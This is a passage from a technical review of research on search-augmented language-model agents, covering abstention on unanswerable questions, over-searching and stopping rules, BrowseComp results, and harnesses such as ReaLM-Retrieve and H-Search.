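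### Enough evidence, or none to find

*DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents on misleading evidence, defines precisely when evidence suffices. Let $K(H_t)$ be the true facts in everything the model has retrieved after $t$ searches, let $\omega$ be one way the world might be, and let $g(\omega)$ be the answer if the world is that way. The answers still possible are

$$\mathcal{A}(H_t) = \{\, g(\omega) : \omega \text{ fits } K(H_t) \,\}$$

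and the evidence suffices when this set has exactly one member. For the *Parasite* question, a page about where Bong's father taught rules out nothing, while a sentence about Bong's own degree at Yonsei leaves one answer. The definition counts only true facts, so a model that tried to apply it would also have to judge which pages to believe.

It is harder to decide that there is nothing to find, because a failed search can mean either a missing fact or a bad query. Suppose the collection holds the fact with probability $q$, and each search finds it with probability $h$ if it is there. After $n$ failed searches, the chance that the collection holds it is

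$$\frac{q(1-h)^n}{q(1-h)^n + (1-q)}$$

Suppose the answer can be found by searching with probability $q = 0.9$, and each query finds it with probability $h = 0.5$ if so (invented numbers). The chance that the answer can be found then falls from 90% to 53% after three failed queries and 22% after five, so a model should be more willing to stop as failures accumulate. This assumes that the queries are independent. Repeating a failed query in nearly the same words adds very little information.

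Other questions can be recognized as unanswerable before any search. In 2026, for example, nobody can know who won the 2030 World Cup, so $q$ is zero from the start and the model should not search.

### OverSearchQA and tokens per correctness

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied how search changes a model's handling of such questions. The team, from Apple and Duke University, assembled a set called OverSearchQA with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable for one of three reasons:

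- Nobody knows the answer, as with the 2030 World Cup.
- The question has a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?").
- Some context is missing. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

The unanswerable questions were matched with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that a model couldn't separate the two by style. Nine models answered every question first without search, then with up to ten searches of an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and its abstention labels matched a person's on 84 of 100 responses.

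To measure cost, Xie and colleagues introduced tokens per correctness (TPC), the total cost of all responses divided by the number of right ones:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,k_q\right)}{\text{number of right responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model generates $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ input tokens (including retrieved text), and makes $k_q$ searches. A response is right if it correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

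In an invented example, a model gets four questions, two of them unanswerable. Without search, it reads 100 tokens and writes 200 for each question, a weighted total of 200 + 25 = 225. It gets one answerable question right and abstains on both unanswerable ones, so its TPC is 900 / 3 = 300. With one search per question, it reads 600 tokens, and the total for each response rises to 200 + 150 + 500 = 850. It now gets both answerable questions right but also answers one of the unanswerable ones, so it still has three right responses and its TPC is 3,400 / 3, or about 1,133.

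Xie and colleagues are too strict in treating a rising TPC as a sign of over-search. If a search at these prices raised the chance of a right response from 50% to 100%, the TPC would still rise from 450 to 850, but most people would find that search worthwhile. TPC measures the cost of a right response, and someone still has to decide whether the response is worth that cost.

The weight of 500 tokens per search is also questionable. The paper derives it from GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million generated tokens and a search price of $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million generated tokens, so for cheap models TPC greatly understates the cost of searching.

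### What search does to abstention

The table gives the results for six of the nine models and the paper's averages for all nine. Accuracies are percentages.

| Model | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Abstention, no search | Abstention, search | TPC, no search | TPC, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 | 176 | 828 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 722 | 1,020 |
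| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 60.7 | 72.1 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 281 | 812 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 62.2 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 1,118 | 1,292 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 221 | 657 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 | 133 | 462 |
| Average of nine | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 | 382 | 765 |

Search raised the average share of right answers by 13.3 points and lowered abstention by 7.0. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. Among the other eight, abstention fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. The harm is real but modest for large models. (The nine scores without search in fact average 53.6, not 54.7, so the overall fall is nearer six points.)

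Whether this is a good trade depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Based on the paper's averages, search lowers the total number of right responses only if about two thirds or more of the questions have no answer. But that count gives the same weight to a confident false answer as to an unhelpful "I don't know", and the false answer can be far worse, for example in medicine.

Models abstained on only 27.7% of questions with missing context without search and 22.0% with it. Abstention rates for the other two question types were above 60% in both conditions. One of the paper's examples is a question about the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, Kimi-K2 answered that there are none, since nobody has shown that Atlantis existed. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

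Xie and colleagues also varied o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, this time with OpenAI's own search tool. The average of answer and abstention accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three. It then stayed roughly flat, ending at 60.1% with a limit of 19, while TPC about doubled from 4,661 to 9,120. Answer accuracy levelled off at a limit of around seven, and abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range.

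Searching is less efficient when the collection is poor. Six models had an average TPC of 2,607 on a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia, compared with 733 on current Wikipedia. Their answers were only 1.3 points less accurate, and they abstained about as often.

Earlier turns of a conversation also affect whether a model abstains, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested this way. After answering several answerable questions, it abstained less often on a final unanswerable one, and the effect grew with the length of the conversation. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly.

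One likely cause of these failures is that people seldom write documents saying that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents suggested this, and 16–20% of the time when none did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents, because questions whose unanswerability is well documented may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable.

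### Whether reasoning models over-search more

Xie and colleagues conclude that over-search is worse in reasoning models. Both reasoning models in the table have a higher TPC than their ordinary counterparts, which seems to support this conclusion, but TPC also counts the reasoning trace, and these models write long traces even without search. Search added fewer tokens per correct response for the reasoning models, with 298 for o4-mini against 652 for GPT-4o-mini, and 174 for Qwen3-235B with thinking against 530 without.

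Search lowered abstention scores in all four models compared, and neither reasoning models nor ordinary ones consistently lost less. The reasoning model o4-mini lost 3.1 points, while GPT-4o-mini lost 5.9. With Qwen3-235B, however, the thinking version lost 2.1 points and the instruct version only 0.3, although that 1.8-point gap is only about eleven questions.

A more direct measure in the paper's appendix is also evidence against the claim. For each correct response, Xie and colleagues stopped the run after fewer and fewer searches to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. o4-mini made 64% more searches than it needed, and GPT-4o-mini made 75% more. However, this measure leaves out questions the models got wrong, and for most models, wrongly answering an unanswerable question used more resources than any other outcome.

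Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered abstention by 1.2 points, or about seven questions, and raised correct answers by 0.5 points. TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, but longer thinking could explain that increase even if the model ran no extra searches.

The claim fits deep research products better. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had the most correct answers and the fewest abstentions in its family, with a TPC of about 38,900. The paper describes this as more than 221 times the TPC of the base configuration, GPT-4o-mini without search. It is about 38 times the TPC of o4-mini with search. The deep research model differs from o4-mini in its search training and harness, so its higher TPC can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

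### Remedies and their price

Xie and colleagues tried four training-free remedies on six models. The last added ten synthetic documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information is unavailable.

| Remedy | Right answers (%) | Abstention (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Telling the model it may answer "I don't know" | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Adding worked examples | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
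| Having the model first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Adding documents that say the information is unavailable | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

The three prompts raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered correct answers by 1.5 to 1.8 points. The simple instruction therefore increases the total number of correct responses, counting abstentions on unanswerable questions, whenever more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. The loss varies by model. Judging the question first lowered GPT-4o-mini's correct answers by 6.1 points, while worked examples lowered o4-mini's by 1.0 point and raised its abstention by 10.6 points. Those examples covered the same types of question as the test (a future president, the capital of the moon, the weather in an unnamed place), so they may help less with other types. The added documents had little effect, perhaps because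 the retriever ranked them below ordinary pages.

Xie and colleagues think such remedies don't fix a basic inability to search rationally. But if a couple of sentences can raise abstention by ten points and lower the cost by a quarter, part of the problem is that models don't treat "I don't know" as an acceptable answer unless told it is.

### Abstention without tools

This problem predates search agents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models without tools on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A typical question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

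Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Varying o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects. The reasoning traces often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers.

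One of the two reasoning models, a distilled version of R1, learned by imitation, so this comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the stage that used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A reward that gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer should have this effect.

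Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain more often if the reward allows for it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking on problems with missing premises, and its abstention rate on such problems rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the model noted the missing information in its reasoning in 77.8% of cases, so it sometimes noticed the gap and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues then trained it to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it wasn't. The reward deducted a point for abstaining on an answerable question. After this training, the model abstained almost every time it noticed that something was missing.

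Two other papers also suggest that models often recognise when a question can't be answered but fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a short instruction to abstain when information is insufficient markedly changed a reasoning model's behaviour, although it added no facts about the problem.

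These results don't transfer directly to a search agent. A missing premise is a reason to stop when a model has no tools, but a search agent should often look for it. A model that has learned to abstain as soon as it notices a gap would miss facts that one query could supply. The agent has to distinguish gaps that a document could fill, such as the year a ship was launched, from gaps that only the user can fill, such as the weight of their dog.

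### Searching on after the evidence runs out

Much of the effort in long searches is wasted. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent open models on 830 very hard questions, using a collection in which people had marked the relevant documents. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of search steps found no new relevant document. The best model, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while GPT-OSS-120B answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

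Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. In 48–64% of the wrong runs, the model never found a document containing the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that it was rational to keep searching in those cases and that the fault lay in the queries. A stopping rule would help more in runs that had found such a document, because 58–74% of the search steps after that point added nothing new, though some may have been useful as checks. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 search steps would keep 86–92% of each model's accuracy, assuming that the model would give the same answer if it stopped earlier.

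The formula for failed searches implies that a model should be more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* with a search tool that they could make fail by making it return paragraphs that belonged to other questions. Sometimes the tool failed throughout, and sometimes it recovered after one to three failures, so neither quitting at once nor searching to the limit of eight actions was always right.

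When asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the models called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they generally kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five such results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

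In the experiment's matched comparison, thinking made Qwen3-32B stop searching sooner but did not make that decision depend on the evidence. When the tool failed throughout, the model answered from memory on 11% of questions with thinking off and 97% with thinking on. When the tool recovered after two failures, the thinking version had already answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Compared at the same step, it was no more likely to stop after only useless results than after a run that included a useful one, although this estimate is imprecise.

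Prompting the models to answer after five useless results worked only partly. When told their action limit, most of the smaller models answered on the last permitted action, and when Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Enforcing the rule in the harness worked better. For Claude Sonnet 5, the only model whose own stopping partly followed the evidence, success with a failing tool rose from 40% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues chose five for tools that recover after at most three failures, and a real search engine might need a different number.

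Past effort may also keep a model searching. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from experiments in small artificial worlds, that agents can stay on an unproductive path because of the work they have already put into it, and that the length of the accumulated text doesn't fully explain this. Other groups have tried adding an external stopping signal. *HALT* (2026) stops a search once the evidence covers each expected reasoning step, which cut redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy. It was tested only on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the effect at 7 billion was small. *SeekerGym* (2026) found that models' estimates of how much they had found were imperfect, but that a separate statistical procedure could calibrate them into usable stopping signals.

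### Stopping too early

Training on search seems to make early stopping rarer and late stopping more common. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1 and ASearcher, with the 7B Qwen2.5 model. The untrained model answered without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. The share of runs that found good evidence but never gave an answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. An overall measure of deviation from answering only on good evidence fell only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309, so much of the change may be a general reluctance to answer.

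Newer and much larger models also stop early when an acceptable result is easy to find. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents on shopping tasks. In its hardest set, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the request but wasn't the best one. Successful runs searched more widely. Agents often said they had searched enough in both failed and successful runs, so this claim is a poor guide to whether they had.

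Deciding when to stop searching is hardest when a plausible answer is available but the evidence doesn't establish it. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested models on the files of real investigations, mostly into transport accidents and vehicle defects. The model requests evidence a few items at a time, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The test included 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined and 23 in which they had found the cause.

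Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 cases whose cause was undetermined. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, found that 91% of Gemini's answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. In one case, about a small plane that hit trees on take-off, Gemini wrote that the exact reason for a weak engine cylinder could not be determined but closed the case anyway.

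Bi and colleagues also removed the evidence supporting a conclusion and compared this with removing the same number of other items. Gemini's rate of closing cases fell by only 7 points, so its decision to close depended little on whether it had that evidence. GPT-6 Sol left about 35 of the 41 undetermined cases open, but it also left open about a fifth of the cases it should have closed.

Bi and colleagues then trained a 9B model on investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. At first the model was cautious, leaving 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but closing only 44.9% of the others. After reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one, it left 85.4% of the undetermined cases open and closed 81.2% of the others, but its decisions depended less on the evidence. When they instead rewarded the judged quality of the conclusion, the model learned never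 to close a case.

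## Long searches, and the model's own plan against outside control

The most commonly used multi-hop test sets need two to four searches per question, and a reasoning trace can easily hold a plan of that length. Implicit planning is harder when a question needs thirty searches, because the model has to keep track of which candidates it has ruled out and which queries it has tried while web pages pile up in its context. The best models now do this well on the main benchmark. There is also good evidence that a harness can help by taking over part of the job, though it is less clear which part matters.

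### What BrowseComp asks

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of long searches. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science and history, each with a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. BrowseComp's developers confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them.

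Reversing the *Parasite* question shows how an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Finding out where Bong Joon Ho studied takes one search. An invented question in BrowseComp's style would leave out his name and ask which film director took a degree in sociology, trained at a film academy after graduating, and has a brother and a father who both taught at universities. An agent could confirm every clue in a minute from one biography, but thousands of people fit each clue alone, so no obvious query leads to that biography. The agent has to propose a candidate, test it against the clues and drop it if one fails, perhaps dozens of times. A large model would probably recognise Bong, so a real test question would need a less famous subject.

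On the open web, a poor search engine can make an agent fail as easily as a poor plan can. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes BrowseComp-Plus, a variant that separates reasoning from retrieval for this reason.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives the percentage of BrowseComp questions answered correctly. The scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with one agent come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are from R&D World (2026), and the rest are from Steel.dev's leaderboard of published scores.

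| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 |

With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the top four models are effectively tied. Small models can do well too. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained for research tasks, scored 84.0% with a limit of 1,500 turns.

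A single agent with a search tool can therefore answer about nine in ten of these questions, and it doesn't always need a huge token budget. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, holds the model fixed and varies the search engine and the number of search turns. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 turns. The 95% range for that result, 86.2% to 91.3%, includes the 90.8% that the same model reached with a budget of ten million tokens.

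This is good evidence that implicit planning can sustain a long search, but developers train these models to use search tools, so the scores don't show what reasoning training contributed. The scores may also be somewhat inflated. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, where an agent can find them while searching.

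BrowseComp also makes it easier to know when to stop than most research does, because an agent that finds the right answer can check it against all the clues. An agent searching for every item of some kind has no similar way to tell that it has finished. In WideSearch, the agent fills in a table and succeeds only if every cell is right. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, reports results on WANDR, where agents build large collections of items with evidence for each. Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% on a relaxed version of the measure, against 68.7% for Fable 5.1, which suggests that this kind of search was improving quickly at the end of 2026.

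### How long searches go wrong

Most steps in the long searches that Liu, Mao and colleagues analysed found no new relevant document.

*DeepWideSearch* (2025), a benchmark for questions that require both many facts and long chains of steps, identifies four causes of failure:

- The agent doesn't reconsider its approach when a search is going badly.
- It relies on parametric knowledge that is out of date or wrong.
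- It reaches the right page but doesn't take enough from it.
- The accumulated text exceeds what the agent can handle.

Better planning could fix the first of these problems, but the last is a memory problem. Even a model with a good plan will repeat searches if the earlier ones are no longer in its context, or if it overlooks them among too many web pages. The order of the queries also matters. ASearcher did well on one GAIA question by looking up the question's unknowns one at a time.

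### Separate planners and several agents

One remedy is to give planning to a separate component. *BrowseMaster* (2025) does this with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the planner and DeepSeek-R1 as the executor. To measure what a separate planner adds, researchers would have to compare this setup with the same model planning for itself, using the same tools and amount of computation.

The multi-agent scores in the table above come fairly close to such a comparison. When one agent divides the work among others, it has to write down what each should do, which is a kind of explicit plan. All five models with both single-agent and multi-agent scores did better with several agents, by 1.8 to 5.3 points. For Mythos 5, the share of wrong answers fell from 12.0% to 6.7%.

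Planning may not be why several agents do better. They usually use more computation and can try more candidates, which would help even without coordination. Each agent also works from its own, shorter text, which eases the memory problem. The scores don't separate these effects.

Wang and colleagues, who built the H-Search harness, tested IRCoT, which searches on a fixed schedule, after every sentence. With Qwen3.6-27B, it found 62.1% of the needed documents on average over five question sets. In Search-R1's loop, where the model chooses its own searches, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B found 60.6%, and GLM-5.2 found 72.0%. So a fixed schedule can make up for a large difference in size, but a strong enough model can find more by choosing its own searches. The measure also favours the schedule, because a model that answers from memory finds no documents.

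The harness can affect results even when it doesn't change who plans. *DRBench Pro* (2026) ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in two research harnesses on the same 24 cases. The open-source harness LangChain Open Deep Research scored 11.67 points higher overall than the benchmark's own harness. About 92% of the model's responses in the LangChain harness summarised web pages, so much of the work it organises is reading. With only 24 cases, the size of the gap is uncertain.

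### ReaLM-Retrieve: a program that interrupts the model

Guo and colleagues moved the search decisions out of the reasoning model altogether. In their system, ReaLM-Retrieve, the model never asks for a search. A program watches the reasoning trace and interrupts it when a document seems likely to help:

1. A small classifier splits the trace into steps, each of which completes one inference. Steps averaged 127 tokens, compared with 23 for a sentence. The classifier learned where steps end from 2,847 traces that people had marked up.
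2. The program gives each finished step an uncertainty score.
3. A small network, the policy, reads the question, the trace, the score and the history of earlier searches. If it puts the value of searching above a threshold of 0.65, the program pauses the model.
4. Another small network turns the current step into a query, and the retriever fetches five passages.
5. The program keeps only the relevant sentences, adds them to the trace and tells the model to continue, using the evidence if it is relevant.

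The uncertainty score for step $r_i$ combines three signals:

$$\text{RSUS}(r_i) = 0.40\,U_{\text{verb}} + 0.35\,U_{\text{ent}} + 0.25\,U_{\text{cons}}$$

$U_{\text{verb}}$ comes from asking the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its current conclusion is correct. The paper describes only dividing this number by 100, but its examples make sense only if high confidence gives a low score. $U_{\text{ent}}$ measures how well the document collection covers the people, places and things named in the step. The program searches for each one and computes an entropy from the match scores. This entropy is high when coverage is thin or ambiguous. To compute $U_{\text{cons}}$, the program has the model continue from an important step in three different ways and measures how much the continuations disagree.

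Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a question asking for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalls that the Wall fell in 1989, with a low $U_{\text{verb}}$ of 0.31, and the program doesn't interrupt. The model then names *Driving Miss Daisy* as the winner, with a $U_{\text{verb}}$ of 0.68 and a $U_{\text{ent}}$ of 0.81. Together these contribute 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55 to the score before the third signal, and the program searches. A second search finds the director. The uncertainty is justified, because *Driving Miss Daisy* was a 1989 film that won in 1990, while *Rain Man* won at the 1989 ceremony. On this question IRCoT searched four times, including for facts the model could recall on its own.

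The policy learned from a reward that includes the cost of searching, unlike a pure outcome reward:

$$R = \text{F1} - \lambda_1 n - \lambda_2 t$$

Here F1 measures how well the answer overlaps with the reference, $n$ is the number of searches and $t$ is the time they take. During training, $\lambda_1$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1. At the final value, a search is worth running only if it raises the expected F1 by more than 0.1, even before counting the delay. This is the rule $p_1 - p_0 > c$ with F1 in place of the chance of a right answer.

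The reward should train the policy to account for whether the collection can help as well as whether the model is unsure. One of the policy's main inputs, $U_{\text{ent}}$, could work against this. Thin coverage of a name raises $U_{\text{ent}}$ and so makes a search more likely, but it also makes the search less likely to find anything.

### What better timing gained

The table gives the results on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four hops. The 671B model is DeepSeek-R1, and the 32B model learned to reason by imitating it.

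| Method | F1, 32B | Searches | F1, 671B | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 | 55.9 | 0 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 | 66.2 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 71.8 | 3.6 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 73.4 | 2.6 |
| ReaLM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 77.8 | 1.9 |

ReaLM-Retrieve scored 5.8 points higher than IRCoT with a 32B model and used 47% fewer searches. Its lead grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop ones. The policy also transferred fairly well, scoring 68.9 on MuSiQue after training on HotpotQA.

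The most useful control replaced the uncertainty score with random triggering. The system still searched 1.8 times per question, but F1 fell to 62.7. Using uncertainty to time the searches therefore raised F1 by 8.5 points at the same number of searches, and randomly timed searches were only slightly better than a single search at the start.

This is strong evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that an outside program times searches better than the reasoning model would. None of the rows is for a reasoning model told to search when it wants to, as in Search-o1. Search-R1 comes closest because its model chooses when to search, but it is a training method, and it is unclear how Guo and colleagues applied it to a 671-billion-parameter model on the eight processors they list. Their token counts also seem inconsistent. Traces on MuSiQue averaged 8.7 steps, which at 127 tokens per step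 would come to about 1,100 tokens, yet the efficiency results give more than 9,000 tokens per question.

The good timing comes partly from the reasoning model. Of the three signals, the model's stated confidence mattered most. Removing it lowered F1 by 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for coverage of names and 0.9 for disagreement between continuations. The program asks the model how sure it is and acts on the answer more consistently than many models act on their own estimates. This fits the gap between knowing and acting that Li, Yue and colleagues found with KAware.

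### Where interrupting did harm

Guo and colleagues examined 847 questions that the system got wrong. In 43%, the collection lacked the needed information, so the search only added noise. In 31%, the program interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches, which pushed it to commit to a hypothesis too early. The other 26% came from bad queries, often because a name was ambiguous, such as "Washington" for the person or the state. They also attribute 18% of failures to evidence that contradicted sound reasoning, which must overlap with the other categories.

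ReaLM-Retrieve did worse than a single initial search on 12% of questions, mostly simple two-hop ones where the first search already found what was needed.

Outside control risks interrupting exploratory reasoning. A controller that uses an uncertainty score to trigger searches can't easily tell whether the model is missing a fact or hasn't settled on a strategy, and a model trying out approaches will be unsure about most of them. A model that issues its own queries can at least finish a line of thought before it searches.

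The timing of the searches fits this explanation. When the model answered correctly, its searches clustered about 20% and 50% of the way through the trace, while on failures they were spread more evenly. Guo and colleagues conclude that badly timed searches disrupt reasoning, but harder questions could also cause both the scattered searches and the wrong answers.

They also report that 73% of successful searches came at points where the model was about to check something, with phrases such as "let me verify". Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the program can search only at the end of a step, and the classifier uses such phrases to find where steps end. Still, the result suggests that the trace often contains a usable search plan that a model without a tool can't carry out.

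These experiments provide little evidence about long searches. Only 4.7% of the MuSiQue questions triggered three or more searches. The correlation between the uncertainty score and the benefit of searching fell from 0.72 to 0.68 after one search, and weakened further after three or more. A system that needed thirty searches would spend most of its run where the score is least reliable.

### H-Search: a harness that keeps the record

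H-Search gives the harness a different job. The model still writes its own queries and decides which documents to keep, but the harness does the bookkeeping. In Search-R1's loop, every query and result goes into one growing text, and the model has to work out from that text how far it has got. H-Search builds a new prompt before each decision, from a record that contains:

- a query plan, which the model writes with a planning tool
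- the documents selected as evidence so far, up to ten
- the other candidates, with excerpts and a note of whether the model has read them
- the searches already tried and what came of the most recent ones.

For the *Parasite* question, the prompt might contain a two-part plan (find the director, then the director's education), one selected page that names Bong, an unread biography among the candidates, and a record of the one search tried. The model only has to pick the next action.

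The harness also limits which actions are available. After a search, the model can only read or select documents. After selecting some, it must judge whether the evidence is sufficient. To continue, it must name a specific missing fact or write a specific query. If it can only ask for more documents or better evidence in general, it is instructed to finish. This rule is meant to reduce aimless searching.

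### Training with hints that the model won't have later

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B inside this harness by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy, or teacher, has the same starting weights but sees extra information: how many of the needed documents the student has selected, how many are missing, which visible candidates are relevant, and whether it is safe to finish. The student sees only the normal prompt. For each token of the student's action, training pushes the student's probabilities $p$ toward the teacher's probabilities $q$:

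$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} w_t\, \frac{1}{m_t} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m_t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{t,\ell} \,\|\, p_{t,\ell}\big)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of decisions in the run, $m_t$ the number of tokens in decision $t$, and $w_t$ a weight that depends on how much the teacher and student disagree. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

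Unlike an outcome reward, this method gives separate feedback on every decision. In the Search-R1 rollout about Britney Spears, the pointless third search got the same credit as the two useful ones. With this method, a teacher told that it is safe to finish should put little probability on another search, so training would discourage that search even if the final answer was right. But the method needs questions whose right documents people have already marked. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 such questions, drawn equally from the training portions of the five datasets they tested on.

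### How much comes from the harness

The table gives average recall over five question sets. Recall is the percentage of the marked documents that ended up in the model's final selection. Every row uses Qwen3.6-27B. FrugalRAG is a search method that trains a model to balance correct answers against the amount of searching.

| System | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| IRCoT | 62.1 |
| FrugalRAG's workflow, no training | 64.7 |
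| FrugalRAG, trained | 68.6 |
| H-Search, no training | 76.3 |
| H-Search, no training, actions unrestricted | 74.0 |
| H-Search, no training, structured record removed | 46.7 |
| H-Search, trained with GRPO | 77.6 |
| H-Search, trained by self-distillation | 79.8 |

The trained system beat the best competitor with the same backbone by 11.2 points. The untrained harness was already 7.7 points ahead, and training added the other 3.5. The gain from training also depends on the harness, since the same self-distillation improved FrugalRAG by less than one point.

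The model's reasoning still mattered inside the harness. With thinking off and a limit of 8 rounds instead of 20, recall was 65.5% before training and 71.4% after, compared with 76.3% and 79.8% in the full version. Wang and colleagues changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect.

Removing the structured record caused the biggest drop, 29.6 points. The benefit of good record-keeping is probably smaller than that, because the reduced version did far worse than IRCoT, which simply accumulates text as it goes. H-Search is built around the record, and removing it leaves the model with less help than a plain search loop would give it. The gap of 12 to 14 points between H-Search and the two untrained systems at the top of the table is a fairer guide, though those systems also differ from H-Search in other ways.

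All these figures measure the evidence found, not the answers. A model that already knows who directed *Parasite* doesn't need to look it up, but skipping that search could halve its recall. In H-Search the model is told to find every relevant document, whereas in Search-R1 it is prompted to answer a question, so this difference may explain part of the gap between H-Search and loops like Search-R1's. Higher recall doesn't always improve answers, as IRCoT's results on one question set showed. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on answers to future work.

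H-Search's selections were also noisy. On the three multi-hop sets, about 52% of the documents the trained system selected were not among the marked ones, compared with 65% for FrugalRAG.

### A deficient plan or a deficient memory

H-Search's gains could mean that models plan their searches badly and need a program to steer them, or that they plan well enough but lose track of what they have found.

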